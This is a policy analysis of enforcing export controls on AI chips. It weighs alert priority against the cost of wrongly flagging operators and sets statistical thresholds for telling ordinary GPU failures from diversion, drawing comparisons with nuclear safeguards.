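- w is its relevance to frontier training, from 0 to 1. New chips that arrive with networking equipment for a leading lab score 1. Age, scattered delivery and good lawful substitutes all lower the score.
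- q is the probability that the chips would go to a dangerous user, such as a military laboratory.
- D is the harm such a user could do with even a few chips, expressed as the size of an ordinary diversion that would be equally bad.

A strict floor would take the larger of the two parts. Adding them is simpler and gives nearly the same answer when one part is much larger than the other.

The next table applies the formula to four invented alerts. D is 2,000 H100-equivalents, and every value of w and q is an assumption.

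| Alert | n | w | q | n·w + q·D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fleet of older chips, buyer unknown | 50,000 | 0.4 | 1% | 20,020 |
| Medium fleet of Blackwell chips, buyer linked to a leading lab | 2,000 | 1 | 1% | 2,020 |
| 56 A100s, buyer probably a military laboratory | 18 | 0.3 | 50% | 1,005 |
| Loose older chips, buyer a reseller | 500 | 0.4 | 1% | 220 |

The 56 A100s now rank above a diversion with 28 times their computing power. That ranking depends heavily on D, which is a judgment about national security and can't be calculated from the number of chips. Officials should set D in advance, so that nobody can raise it later to justify a decision already made. They should also require more than a university's ordinary ties to the state before setting q much above its usual level.

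A range of about 0.3 to 1 seems reasonable for w. A much lower value would imply that scattered chips hardly matter, but labs use most of their compute for work that such chips can often do. Within that range, w changes the result by a factor of about three, while the small and large fleets differ in size by a factor of nearly 800. Size will therefore usually determine the ranking among ordinary buyers. The importance of a small alert depends on the buyer, so an analyst with an hour to investigate one should use it to find out who was going to receive the chips.

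## What a wrong flag costs operators, suppliers and governments

A wrong flag can mean a few days of paperwork for an honest operator or the loss of most of its business, depending on the escalation step. The cost of a wrong flag, F, therefore needs a separate estimate for each of the four steps. Operators bear most of this cost, but suppliers, host countries and the enforcing agency also bear some.

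| Escalation step | Operator | Supplier | Host country | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator query | Staff time and legal advice | Almost nothing | Nothing, if the query stays private | Almost nothing |
| On-site inspection | Staff time, downtime, nervous lenders if word gets out | Little | Officials' time | Some goodwill |
| Shipment hold | Lost rent on delayed chips, customers who go elsewhere | Delayed or lost sales | Delayed investment | Complaints from exporters |
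| Public listing or prosecution | Loss of suppliers, landlords, lenders and customers | Loss of the buyer, and sometimes of similar buyers | Damage to its name as a place to invest | Lost court cases, less help next time |

The table leaves out inspectors' wages and airfares, which belong in K.

The formula doesn't specify whose losses should count. A US official might give a Malaysian company's losses less weight than an American company's, which would lower F and every threshold. The estimates below weight all losses equally, regardless of who bears them.

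### Queries and inspections are cheap while they stay private

If answering a query takes 40 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, it costs the operator $6,000, almost regardless of fleet size. The cost will be higher where there are few records. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, notes that Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their end users, so an honest operator there may have no official record to show.

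An inspection might take 160 hours of staff time, or $24,000. If the inspectors also have the operator take a medium fleet of 2,000 chips offline for eight hours, the lost rent adds about $52,000, though testing only a sample would cost less.

These sums hold only if nobody else finds out. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you." YTL Power, a power company whose group runs data centers, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about $1.4 billion), within days in November 2026. Investors were trying to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed, which was under investigation. They were also expecting new US chip controls that week, so the Megaspeed case explains only part of the fall. Still, the investigation was into a customer, not YTL itself. A leaked inspection could easily cost an operator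 more than a shipment hold that stays private.

### The price of a shipment hold

The main cost of a mistaken hold is the rent an operator would have earned from the delayed chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median advertised prices for an H100 in November 2026 of $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 an hour reserved in advance. Customers often pay less than advertised prices. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of transactions was at $2.74 an hour in mid-October.

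A 30-day hold lasts 720 hours, so at the reserved price a hold on 2,000 H100s costs

2,000 × 720 × $3.26 ≈ $4.7 million

| Price per hour | Small fleet (64) | Medium fleet (2,000) | Large fleet (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | $126,000 | $3.9 million | $99 million |
| $3.26 | $150,000 | $4.7 million | $117 million |
| $3.92 | $181,000 | $5.6 million | $141 million |

The same prices work fairly well for newer chips. A B200 rents for $7.99 on demand and counts as 2.5 H100s, or $3.20 per H100-equivalent. The B300 rents for $3.73 per H100-equivalent. The method would understate the cost for A100s, which rent for about $6 per H100-equivalent, but a hold mostly affects new chips.

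An operator's loss may be smaller than the lost rent, because the operator saves electricity and some of the chips would have stood idle anyway. It can also run the chips for an extra month at the end of their lives, though for less money. V100s, which date from before 2020, still rent for about $0.99 an hour. But the operator may owe penalties to customers and interest on an empty building. Lost rent seems a reasonable estimate of the loss from a one-month hold, but it is probably too low for a six-month hold, by which time customers will have signed with someone else.

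The supplier loses much less. At the price in Megaspeed's H100 order, 2,000 chips cost about $61 million. If the supplier waits a month for that money, it loses $0.4 million at an assumed interest rate of 8% a year. It may lose nothing if another buyer takes the chips, and data center companies were still saying in November that demand exceeded supply.

For a 30-day hold to have a break-even probability p* of 10%, the harm it averts must be nine times the lost rent, leaving K aside. By these figures, that is about $21,000 per H100-equivalent, or roughly 70% of what Megaspeed agreed to pay for an H100. An official then has to judge only whether keeping one H100 from a barred user is worth $21,000.

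In the earlier example, where 60 silent chips lead to a hold on 10,000 new ones, an honest operator would lose $23 million a month, or about $390,000 per silent chip.

### Three companies that the US listed and later cleared

WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, went through something close to a public version of a silent-chip alert. In February 2022, BIS put two of its subsidiaries on the Unverified List, which names companies whose use of US goods BIS could not confirm. US exporters can still sell to listed companies but must complete extra procedures. WuXi told investors that its business would not suffer. Yicai Global's *Wuxi Biologics Halts Trading After Shares Plunge by Record 32%* reports that the shares fell by as much as 32% that morning and were down 23% when trading stopped.

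Little of that fall came from the wider market. Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index lost only 1% that day, according to The Young Reporter's *Hong Kong stocks slip on Wuxi Biologics’ record 32 percent slump* (2022). After trading resumed, Wuxi Biologics' share-price loss reached 28% for the week, according to a blog post, Awesome Capital's *Wuxi Biologics Shares Fall Further on Uncertain Outlook* (2022).

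The company attributed the listing to delayed verifications. According to WuXi Biologics (2022), one subsidiary passed an on-site check in June 2022, and BIS removed it from the list on October 7, eight months after adding it. BIS removed the other subsidiary on December 16, after ten months. Apparently no one has published an estimate of how much of the loss shareholders recovered.

Xiaomi, the phone maker, got faster relief by going to court. The Defense Department named it a Chinese military company on January 14, 2021, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares starting March 15. A federal court suspended the designation on March 12 (Morrison Foerster, 2021). The judge expected Xiaomi to win and wanted to spare it "irreparable harm", according to Caixin (2021). The government formally removed Xiaomi in late May, just over four months after listing it (Jin, 2021, *U.S. Removes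 Xiaomi from List of Banned Chinese Companies*).

The China Project's *Chinese mobile phone leader Xiaomi removed from Pentagon blacklist* (2021) reports that Xiaomi's shares fell 20% in January and rose 6% in May on news of the removal. A 6% rise after a 20% fall recovers about a quarter of the loss. The full recovery may have been larger, since some investors could have bought back in after the March ruling.

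The third company, Arrow Electronics, is closest to the chip trade. It is a US distributor of electronic components, and BIS put several of its units on the Entity List in October 2025 for allegedly helping Iranian proxies buy US technology. Less than two weeks later, Arrow said the units would be removed, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025). BIS formally removed them on November 10, about a month after the listing. By Arrow's account, BIS had also mixed up two companies. A Reuters report by Freifeld quotes Arrow as saying that one listed Hong Kong company was not an affiliate, but that the six aliases BIS had listed for it were.

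None of these cases is a perfect example of a wrong flag. BIS never accused WuXi of diversion. Arrow's removal rested partly on promises to improve its compliance, so it did not fully clear the company. Xiaomi's case was about military ties and the sale of its shares.

### How far drugs and phones can stand in for data centers

These companies' percentage losses probably understate how much a listing would hurt an honest data center operator. WuXi needed US controllers for its bioreactors, but it could keep making drugs with the equipment it had. A company that rents out Nvidia chips depends on one US supplier for its main product. It may also have borrowed heavily to buy the chips and be leasing the building they are in.

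After BIS listed Megaspeed and six related firms in November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centers not to host the seven firms, lease space to them or provide them with services (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A listed operator could therefore lose the use of chips it already has.

If a listing idles an operator's entire fleet for eight months, as long as the first WuXi subsidiary spent on the list, the operator loses about $38 million on a medium fleet or $950 million on a large one, at $3.26 an hour. If BIS cleared the operator in a month, as it did Arrow, the losses would be $5 million and $125 million. These sums leave out bankruptcy, a real possibility for a small operator with loans to repay. The companies with well-documented clearances are large and could afford to wait and hire lawyers.

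Share prices may also exaggerate the loss. The first day's trading reflects panic and fear of further measures as well as expected losses. WuXi and Xiaomi are Chinese companies, and investors may have feared further US action against them more than they would against a Malaysian or Brazilian operator. A fall in share value already includes expected lost rent, so an official should count only one of the two.

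### Suppliers lose more than one customer

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, measured what happens to US suppliers when BIS lists their Chinese customers. They matched the lists to data on who sells to whom, then compared affected suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry. Affected suppliers' shares fell by an extra 2.5%, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms.

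Suppliers' caution caused part of the damage. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed ones. They also did not build new relationships with customers in the US or friendly countries over the next three years. A supplier of scarce AI chips should have less trouble finding new buyers.

These figures cover both deserved and undeserved listings, so they aren't estimates of F. Some of the loss may also be temporary. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (2025), a New York Fed study of mutual funds, finds that affected suppliers' share prices later recover. The recovery could mean forced selling had pushed the prices too low, or that investors now demand a higher return for holding a riskier company.

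A supplier loses the sale whether its customer is guilty or honest, so strictly this cost belongs in K. Moving it there changes p* only slightly when the averted harm is large. With an averted harm of 9 and a total cost of 1, p* is 10% if the whole cost is in F and 10.5% if half of it is in K. But K then grows with the size of the order, whereas the earlier illustrations kept it fixed.

### How host governments have reacted

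US enforcement abroad depends on other countries' police and customs officers. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, describes an Indonesian raid on a Megaspeed subsidiary, part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Officials found server racks with no GPUs. If a US agency embarrasses a host government by wrongly flagging an honest company, it may not get such help again.

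Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). The complaint is about too little information, not a false accusation, but it suggests that sharing evidence early would help preserve goodwill.

Malaysia has mostly cooperated. Since July 2025, it has required permits for US AI chips leaving the country. In November 2026, its trade ministry began checking with customs whether imported chips had gone elsewhere, and the government was considering a law to monitor data centers' operations and chip use, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies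 go only to the United States. But he refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

The other governments covered by the November rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries, have been fairly restrained. Singapore defended its reputation and began asking how its companies could get trusted access. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia asked its industry what the effects would be. Garekar points out that the rule exempts American cloud companies while local operators in Singapore need licenses, which gives host governments a reason to resent it even if no local company is wrongly flagged.

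State-backed companies in the Gulf have bargained for access to US chips. In 2023 and 2024, G42 of Abu Dhabi faced US concerns that technology might leak to China through it. In response, it agreed to phase out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements.

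The economic stakes for a host country can be very large. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021 (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled, with delays of up to six months expected. One industry source told Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never get built. In early December, however, Hashim's *Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitemen pelabur ke Malaysia* (2026) reported that the curbs had not weakened investors' commitment. The same day, Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

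These investment losses don't belong in F, because they come mainly from a rule that applies to every operator in a country and from uncertainty about what Washington would do next. A single wrong flag would do far less damage, unless the host country read it as a sign of a wider crackdown.

### Fixed costs, growing costs and jumps

The illustrative figures below assume a 30-day hold, an eight-month listing that idles the whole fleet, and a price of $3.26 an hour.

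| Wrong flag | Small fleet | Medium fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator query | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| On-site inspection | $26,000 | $76,000 | $1.3 million |
| Shipment hold | $150,000 | $4.7 million | $117 million |
| Public listing | $1.2 million | $38 million | $950 million |

The cost of a query is almost entirely fixed. An inspection has a fixed cost for staff time and a further cost that grows with the number of machines tested. The costs of holds and listings grow roughly in proportion to the size of the fleet. If the harm of diversion is also mostly proportional to fleet size, p* for a hold should be about the same for medium and large fleets.

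A state-backed operator adds a cost that has little to do with size, because its government may take the flag as an accusation against itself. One way to write this is

F = A + f·n + s·G

A is the fixed cost, f is the cost per H100-equivalent, n is the number of H100-equivalents affected, s is the probability that the government takes offense, and G is the diplomatic cost if it does. The next table uses invented values of $20,000 for A and $50 million for G. It also uses the 30-day hold, assumes $21,000 of averted harm per H100-equivalent, and leaves out K.

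| Operator | p*, small fleet | p*, medium fleet | p*, large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private (s = 0) | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| State-backed (s = 50%) | 95% | 41% | 12% |

The diplomatic damage hardly matters for a large fleet but nearly rules out a hold on a small one. A private query, for which s is close to zero, is therefore the best response to small alerts about state-backed operators. The result would change if G grew with the size of the fleet, as it might if the hold stopped a national flagship project. One risk is that state-backed operators learn that small diversions are safe.

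G has the least evidence behind it of any number in this section. There appears to be no public case in which the US held back chips from a state-backed operator that later proved innocent. The governments above were reacting to a general rule or to suspicions that had some basis.

### Ways to make a wrong flag cheaper

Anything that lowers F also lowers p*, so an agency that treats honest operators better can afford to act on weaker evidence.

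The easiest improvement is to make first contact confidential. BIS cleared the Arrow units after reviewing additional information about how they were related, and it could have asked for some of that information before publishing their names. A private query would also have avoided the sort of fall in share price that YTL's shareholders suffered. But a query also warns a guilty operator. If an official thinks guilt is likely, a short, private hold on new deliveries can start the same day as the query.

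Time limits matter most for holds, since lost rent builds up daily. In the next table, the averted harm stays at $21,000 per H100-equivalent and only the length of the hold changes.

| Length of hold | p* |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.5% |
| 30 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 25% |
| 180 days | 40% |

This works only if inspectors settle the case before the hold ends. If a guilty operator can get its chips by waiting seven days, it loses almost nothing, and r, the share of harm averted, falls to near zero. A sensible limit on the hold is therefore the time an inspection actually takes, extended only if the operator obstructs the inspectors.

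Deadlines can also hurt honest operators. Crosignani and colleagues note that if BIS can't complete a check on a company on the Unverified List within 60 days, it starts moving the company to the more restrictive Entity List. That puts useful pressure on an operator that refuses entry, but an operator whose own government is slow to admit US inspectors can do little about the delay. The 60 days shouldn't include delays the operator didn't cause.

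Clearing an operator quickly may save more than any other change. At least 40% of the first WuXi subsidiary's time on the list came after it had passed its check. Voting rules also slow removals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) explains that the interagency committee in charge adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so one department can keep an honest company on the list. If listings lapsed unless a majority renewed them, one department could no longer do this, but guilty companies would also come off the list if the committee fell behind.

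Agencies also need to say explicitly when they have cleared a company. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said that its visits to data centers where Megaspeed's local arm was a tenant did not mean it had cleared the company. That was reasonable for an open case, but if an agency never says that a case is closed, an honest operator that has passed an inspection has nothing to show its lenders. At almost no cost, the agency could issue a short letter stating what the inspectors checked and when.

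### Does tracking itself drive buyers away?

Some of the opposition to location checks is about tracking itself rather than wrong flags. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the following week it argued publicly that building in backdoors and kill switches would damage trust in US technology. A foreign buyer may reasonably worry that a chip that reports its location to an American company could later be shut down remotely.

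Senator Cotton argued the opposite in his 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, saying that if chips' locations can be verified, the government can relax its controls and allow larger shipments to more countries. The November 2026 rule already makes a similar trade on a small scale. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters must report the deliveries to US-headquartered users that the rule exempts from licensing.

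The limited evidence favors Cotton's side, at least for software that doesn't control the chip. Customers had used Nvidia's free tracking tool on more than 100,000 chips before the company decided to require it of foreign neoclouds. Nvidia probably wouldn't have required it if it expected to lose many sales, although it was also under heavy political pressure. For buyers in the five countries, the alternative to a tracked chip may now be a long wait for a license or no chip.

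Nobody appears to have measured how many sales have been lost because of tracking. One could estimate this by comparing orders before and after Nvidia's requirement takes effect, using countries outside the five so that the new license rule doesn't distort the result.

Sales lost because of tracking don't belong in F. They occur even if no chip ever triggers an alert, so they affect whether location checks are worthwhile, but not when to escalate. But wrong flags can add to these losses. A buyer who sees an honest competitor lose months of deliveries over a network fault has a good reason to avoid tracked chips, and an official who expects that reaction should include the resulting lost sales in the cost of a hold.

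## Telling a real loss from ordinary noise in fleets of different sizes

An honest operator with 50,000 chips will probably lose one to hardware failure every day or two, while an operator with 64 may go three years without losing any. If every missing chip triggered its own alert, the large operator would be under constant suspicion. Officials can avoid this by comparing the number of chips missing from a fleet with the number an honest fleet of that size would normally lose.

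### How many chips an honest fleet loses

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056 Nvidia AI chips (GPUs) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days. Those six replacements in 11.7 million GPU-hours work out to a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, which is the rate Avellar and Grunewald use.

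If the three example fleets consist entirely of H100s, the expected number of replacements at that rate is 0.3 a year for the small fleet, 9 for the medium one and 225 for the large one. When chips fail independently, the actual count varies around this mean according to a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or 3 chips for the medium fleet and 15 for the large one. A common convention is to investigate any count at least three standard deviations above the mean. For the small fleet, where the expected count is close to zero, calculating the chance of each count directly is easier.

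| Fleet | Expected losses a year | Alert line | Chance that an honest fleet reaches the line | Extra losses needed to reach it | Extra losses as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (64) | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3% | about 3 | 4% |
| Medium (2,000) | 9 | 18 | 0.5% | 9 | 0.45% |
| Large (50,000) | 225 | 270 | 0.2% | 45 | 0.09% |

A smuggler can therefore hide more chips in a large fleet, but a smaller share of it. The large fleet is 25 times the size of the medium one but can hide only five times as many missing chips, because random variation grows with the square root of fleet size. A diversion of 9 chips from the medium fleet would exceed the threshold only about half the time. To exceed it 95% of the time, a diversion would have to involve 14 chips from the medium fleet or about 70 from the large one.

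Simpler rules work badly for some fleet sizes. If the threshold were 10 missing chips for every fleet, an honest medium fleet would reach it in about 41% of years and an honest large fleet would reach it every year, while a small operator could sell nine of its 64 chips without triggering an alert. A threshold of 1% of the fleet has the opposite problem. One broken chip would put a small fleet over it, so about a quarter of honest small operators would trigger an alert each year, but a large operator could lose 275 more chips than expected before triggering one.

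When a fleet's losses reach the escalation threshold, that is evidence of diversion, but officials still need Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of diversion. If BIS monitored 1,000 medium-sized fleets with no diversion, about five a year would reach the 18-loss threshold by chance.

### How far to trust the 0.45%

Six replacements are very few to base a rate on. They are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.16% to 1% a year, or 3 to 20 expected losses in a medium fleet. The H100s' rate was about twice the A100s', but that may be luck, since only two H100s were replaced. The center's GPUs were busy only 41% to 51% of the time on average, so a company that trains models around the clock might break GPUs at a higher rate.

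*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a far higher figure from IBM, which experienced hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. In a fleet of 2,000, that would be 40 to 100 failures a month. IBM counted many kinds of hardware failure, while the Illinois figure covers only GPUs that the center physically replaced. But a machine sent away for repair also leaves a gap in the rack. An official who applied the Illinois rate to an operator like IBM and counted machines under repair as missing would probably flag the operator within the first month.

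It makes sense to use 0.45% only as a starting point and to replace it with figures from operators using the same chips in similar conditions. An operator's own history is also useful, but if the operator has been diverting chips from the start, its history will make diversion look normal.

### A silent chip is usually still there

A replacement rate counts only chips that are permanently gone, but chips that are down for an hour can also miss a round of pings. Cui and colleagues put the availability of machines with H100s at about 99.3%. If a machine that is down can't answer, 0.7% of an honest fleet will be unresponsive at any moment, or about 14 chips in the medium fleet and 350 in the large one. The 350 already exceed the annual line of 270.

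Repeating the check removes most of this noise. In three incidents that Cui and colleagues describe, recovery took two minutes, 19 hours and 23 hours. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting could fix 73%. Neither figure measures how often chips go silent, because a chip may still answer pings after its training job crashes. But both show that a failure often leaves the chip usable and in place.

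Some chips stay silent for longer without being broken. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, operators take machines out of service for confirmed faults, for poor performance and sometimes as a precaution. A chip that has been silent for a month may therefore still be in its rack with the power off, and asking the operator to switch it on can confirm this.

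Officials should also count distinct chips instead of alerts. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list the causes of 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Seven machines caused all 37 interruptions that involved numerical errors. The same team estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day, and few of those failures would mean that a chip had left the data center.

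### When many chips fail together

The lines of 18 and 270 assume that chips fail independently, but chips often fail together. When a switch at the top of a rack fails, for example, it cuts off every machine connected to it (*The Computer System Trail*, 2026). A power outage can do the same to a whole building. Even inside a single machine, 42% of the errors that Cui and colleagues recorded on the links between A100s affected two or more GPUs.

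Rack switches don't fail often, but one failure is enough to cross the line. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051% of its rack switches crash or have critical errors each month. Suppose that each switch serves 32 chips and carries their replies to pings. A medium fleet would have about 63 switches and roughly a one-in-three chance of such a failure in a year, and the failure would silence 32 chips at once. A large fleet would have nine or ten of these failures a year. (Alibaba connects each machine to two switches so that losing one doesn't cut it off.)

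Heat and faulty software are shared causes that work more slowly and do permanent damage. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) models failures among more than 30,000 GPUs that served in the Titan supercomputer over seven years. The model allows GPUs in neighboring cabinets to fail at similar times because they share warm air, and GPUs close together in the network to do so because they tend to work on the same jobs. Salpekar and colleagues found that a firmware bug in Meta's storage drives was behind a growing number of failures. A bug like that can affect every machine with the same drive, so its effects don't average out in a bigger fleet.

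There are two simple corrections. If chips fail in groups of k, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √k. If honest operators' failure rates differ by some percentage, because of heat, workload or a bad batch, that percentage of the expected count has to go into the standard deviation as well:

standard deviation = √(m + (v·m)²)

Here m is the expected number of losses and v is the typical variation in the rate. The table uses invented values for both corrections.

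| Assumption | Alert line, medium fleet | Alert line, large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Chips fail independently | 18 | 270 |
| Chips fail in groups of eight, like those in one server | 34 | 352 |
| Honest failure rates vary by 30% | 21 | 432 |

The last row matters most for large fleets, because random noise averages out as a fleet grows but an error in the expected rate does not. With 30% variation, a large operator could lose 207 chips more than expected before reaching the line, instead of 45. Those 207 chips are 0.4% of its fleet, close to the 0.6% for a medium operator, so most of the large fleet's advantage in percentage terms disappears.

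Wider alert limits let smugglers take more chips unnoticed, so it is better to remove the noise where possible. Analysts can treat chips that stop reporting together as one event. *The Computer System Trail* describes a method that groups failures when each follows the last by less than 120 seconds, a gap its designers chose because longer ones made little difference. A smuggler could exploit this grouping by cutting the power to a rack and stealing it, so analysts should keep the event open until the chips come back online, as nearly all of them do after an ordinary outage.

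The best remedy for chips that never come back is a record of where each one went. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes requiring sellers to tell BIS about secondhand sales and about chips that are lost or destroyed. If operators also had to keep dead chips, or proof that the manufacturer had taken them back, an inspector could check the serial numbers of the nine chips a medium fleet loses in a normal year. Only unexplained losses would then matter, and an honest operator should have close to none, whatever the size of its fleet.

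### Errors in the pings themselves

Ping checks infer distance from delay, so a network fault can make a whole site appear to have moved. In the tests that IAPS cites, the median error was under 100 km, but false alerts come from the largest errors, which a median doesn't show. The tests used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. IAPS warns that internet providers in places with less developed networks may send domestic traffic through another country, so accuracy in Southeast Asia could be worse.

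In one method that IAPS recommends, landmarks ping one another to measure how far a signal usually travels in a given time. Those measurements are used to set a maximum distance for each delay, so that about 95% of them fall within the limit. If readings from chips exceeded the limit equally often, one reading in 20 would wrongly rule out the chip's true location. Assuming the fastest possible signal would avoid this error, but it would widen the circle of possible locations.

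In a medium fleet of 2,000 chips, a 5% error rate would produce 100 wrong locations per round if each reading were independent. But chips in one building share its cables, so their readings would probably all be right in most rounds and all be wrong in a few. Wrong-place alerts should therefore count once per site. IAPS suggests taking readings over hours or days and flagging only a consistent pattern. Three independent errors in a row, at 5% each, would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. But a permanent detour in the network would give the same wrong location every time, and detecting it would require tracing the route or asking the internet provider.

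### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector who can't examine every chip can check a random sample. If a tenth of the chips are missing, each check has a 90% chance of finding a chip where it should be, and 29 checks in a row have only a 5% chance of finding no gap. In general, the number of checks needed is

checks = log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − share missing)

At 95% confidence, this is roughly 3 divided by the share missing.

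| Missing chips | Share missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 500 of 2,000 | 25% | 11 |
| 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 45 of 50,000 | 0.09% | about 3,300 |

Detecting a loss of 500 chips takes 11 checks in a medium fleet and 299 in a large one. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find the 45 chips that a smuggler could take without crossing the large fleet's counting line. In a small fleet, the inspector may as well check all 64 chips.

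The formula assumes that each check is independent and that inspectors always notice a gap. Smugglers are likely to remove whole servers, so an inspector learns much less from checking 29 chips in four servers than from checking one chip in each of 29 servers. If dummy machines fool the inspector half the time, finding a 10% loss takes 59 checks instead of 29.

Samples also turn up honest losses. Suppose an operator has removed 0.45% of its chips over a year and nobody has updated the record. An inspector making 299 checks would have a 74% chance of finding at least one chip missing, even though the operator has diverted nothing. With 11 checks, the chance would be only 5%. One missing chip is therefore fairly strong evidence of diversion if it turns up in a few checks, but almost worthless as evidence in a large fleet until the inspector learns what happened to that chip.

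Operators could also send the sampled chips to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving them 24 to 48 hours to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. They argue that this would add only a small fraction to the roughly nine swaps a year that data centers already make per 2,000 chips. That holds only for very small samples. A request for 29 chips would be more than three times that annual number, while a request for one chip would have a 10% chance of exposing a 10% diversion.

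*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Aarne and Grunewald, proposes that private auditors visit data centers, check the number of servers, and pick a few at random for closer inspection. About 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 a visit. That seems low for a visit that has to include the 299 checks needed to find a 1% loss.

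### Shavit's calculation

The idea of monitoring computing through random chip checks goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a way to verify rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm from the serial number that the owner hadn't secretly resold them, and compare the fingerprints with the owner's account of its training.

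Shavit's formula has the same form as the one above, but it replaces the share of chips missing with the share that took part in a forbidden run, multiplied by the probability that a chip saved a fingerprint during the inspection period. If chips save one fingerprint every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, this probability is about 95%. If it were 100%, the formula for a single period would reduce to the simpler version above.

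Shavit's results also show that larger stocks of chips require larger samples. To have 90% confidence of detecting a training run that would occupy 314 H100s for a year, inspectors would need to sample 7 chips a year from an owner with 1,000, 771 from an owner with 100,000, and about 77,000 from a stock of 10 million. The last figure matters because several owners could each contribute a few chips to one run. Shavit proposes treating them all as a single large owner, which requires a much bigger sample.

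Even so, the work looked manageable. Shavit estimated that finding a run of about 10^25 operations in a world with 10 million faster chips would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

### What nuclear inspectors do about large plants

The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its detection goals are fixed amounts, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, because a country would need roughly that much for one bomb. The goals are the same for a small laboratory and a huge plant, which makes sense because a bomb does the same damage wherever the material came from.

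At a large plant, measurement error can be bigger than the goal of 8 kg. Japan's Rokkasho plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1% of that plutonium, the uncertainty over a year is 80 kg, ten times the goal. A threshold set at three standard deviations would be 240 kg, enough for 30 bombs.

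One remedy is to balance the material accounts more often. In a month the plant would process about 670 kg, so the same 1% error would be 6.7 kg and the threshold about 20 kg. This makes sudden thefts much easier to detect, but the threshold is still above 8 kg, and slow diversion over many months remains harder to see. The safeguards at Rokkasho therefore also include instruments that follow the liquid through the tanks, cameras and seals, and inspectors with an on-site laboratory.

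Monthly counts would help with chips as well. A medium fleet should lose fewer than one chip a month, so ten losses in one month would be extraordinary, while ten in a year would be normal. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium in solution, since each one has a serial number and there is no need to estimate how much is left in the pipes. Most of the uncertainty in a chip count comes from poor records and from chips that temporarily stop reporting, and better bookkeeping and repeated checks can reduce both. An agency would have a realistic chance of detecting a fixed number of missing chips at every operator, which is the kind of goal the IAEA sets for plutonium.

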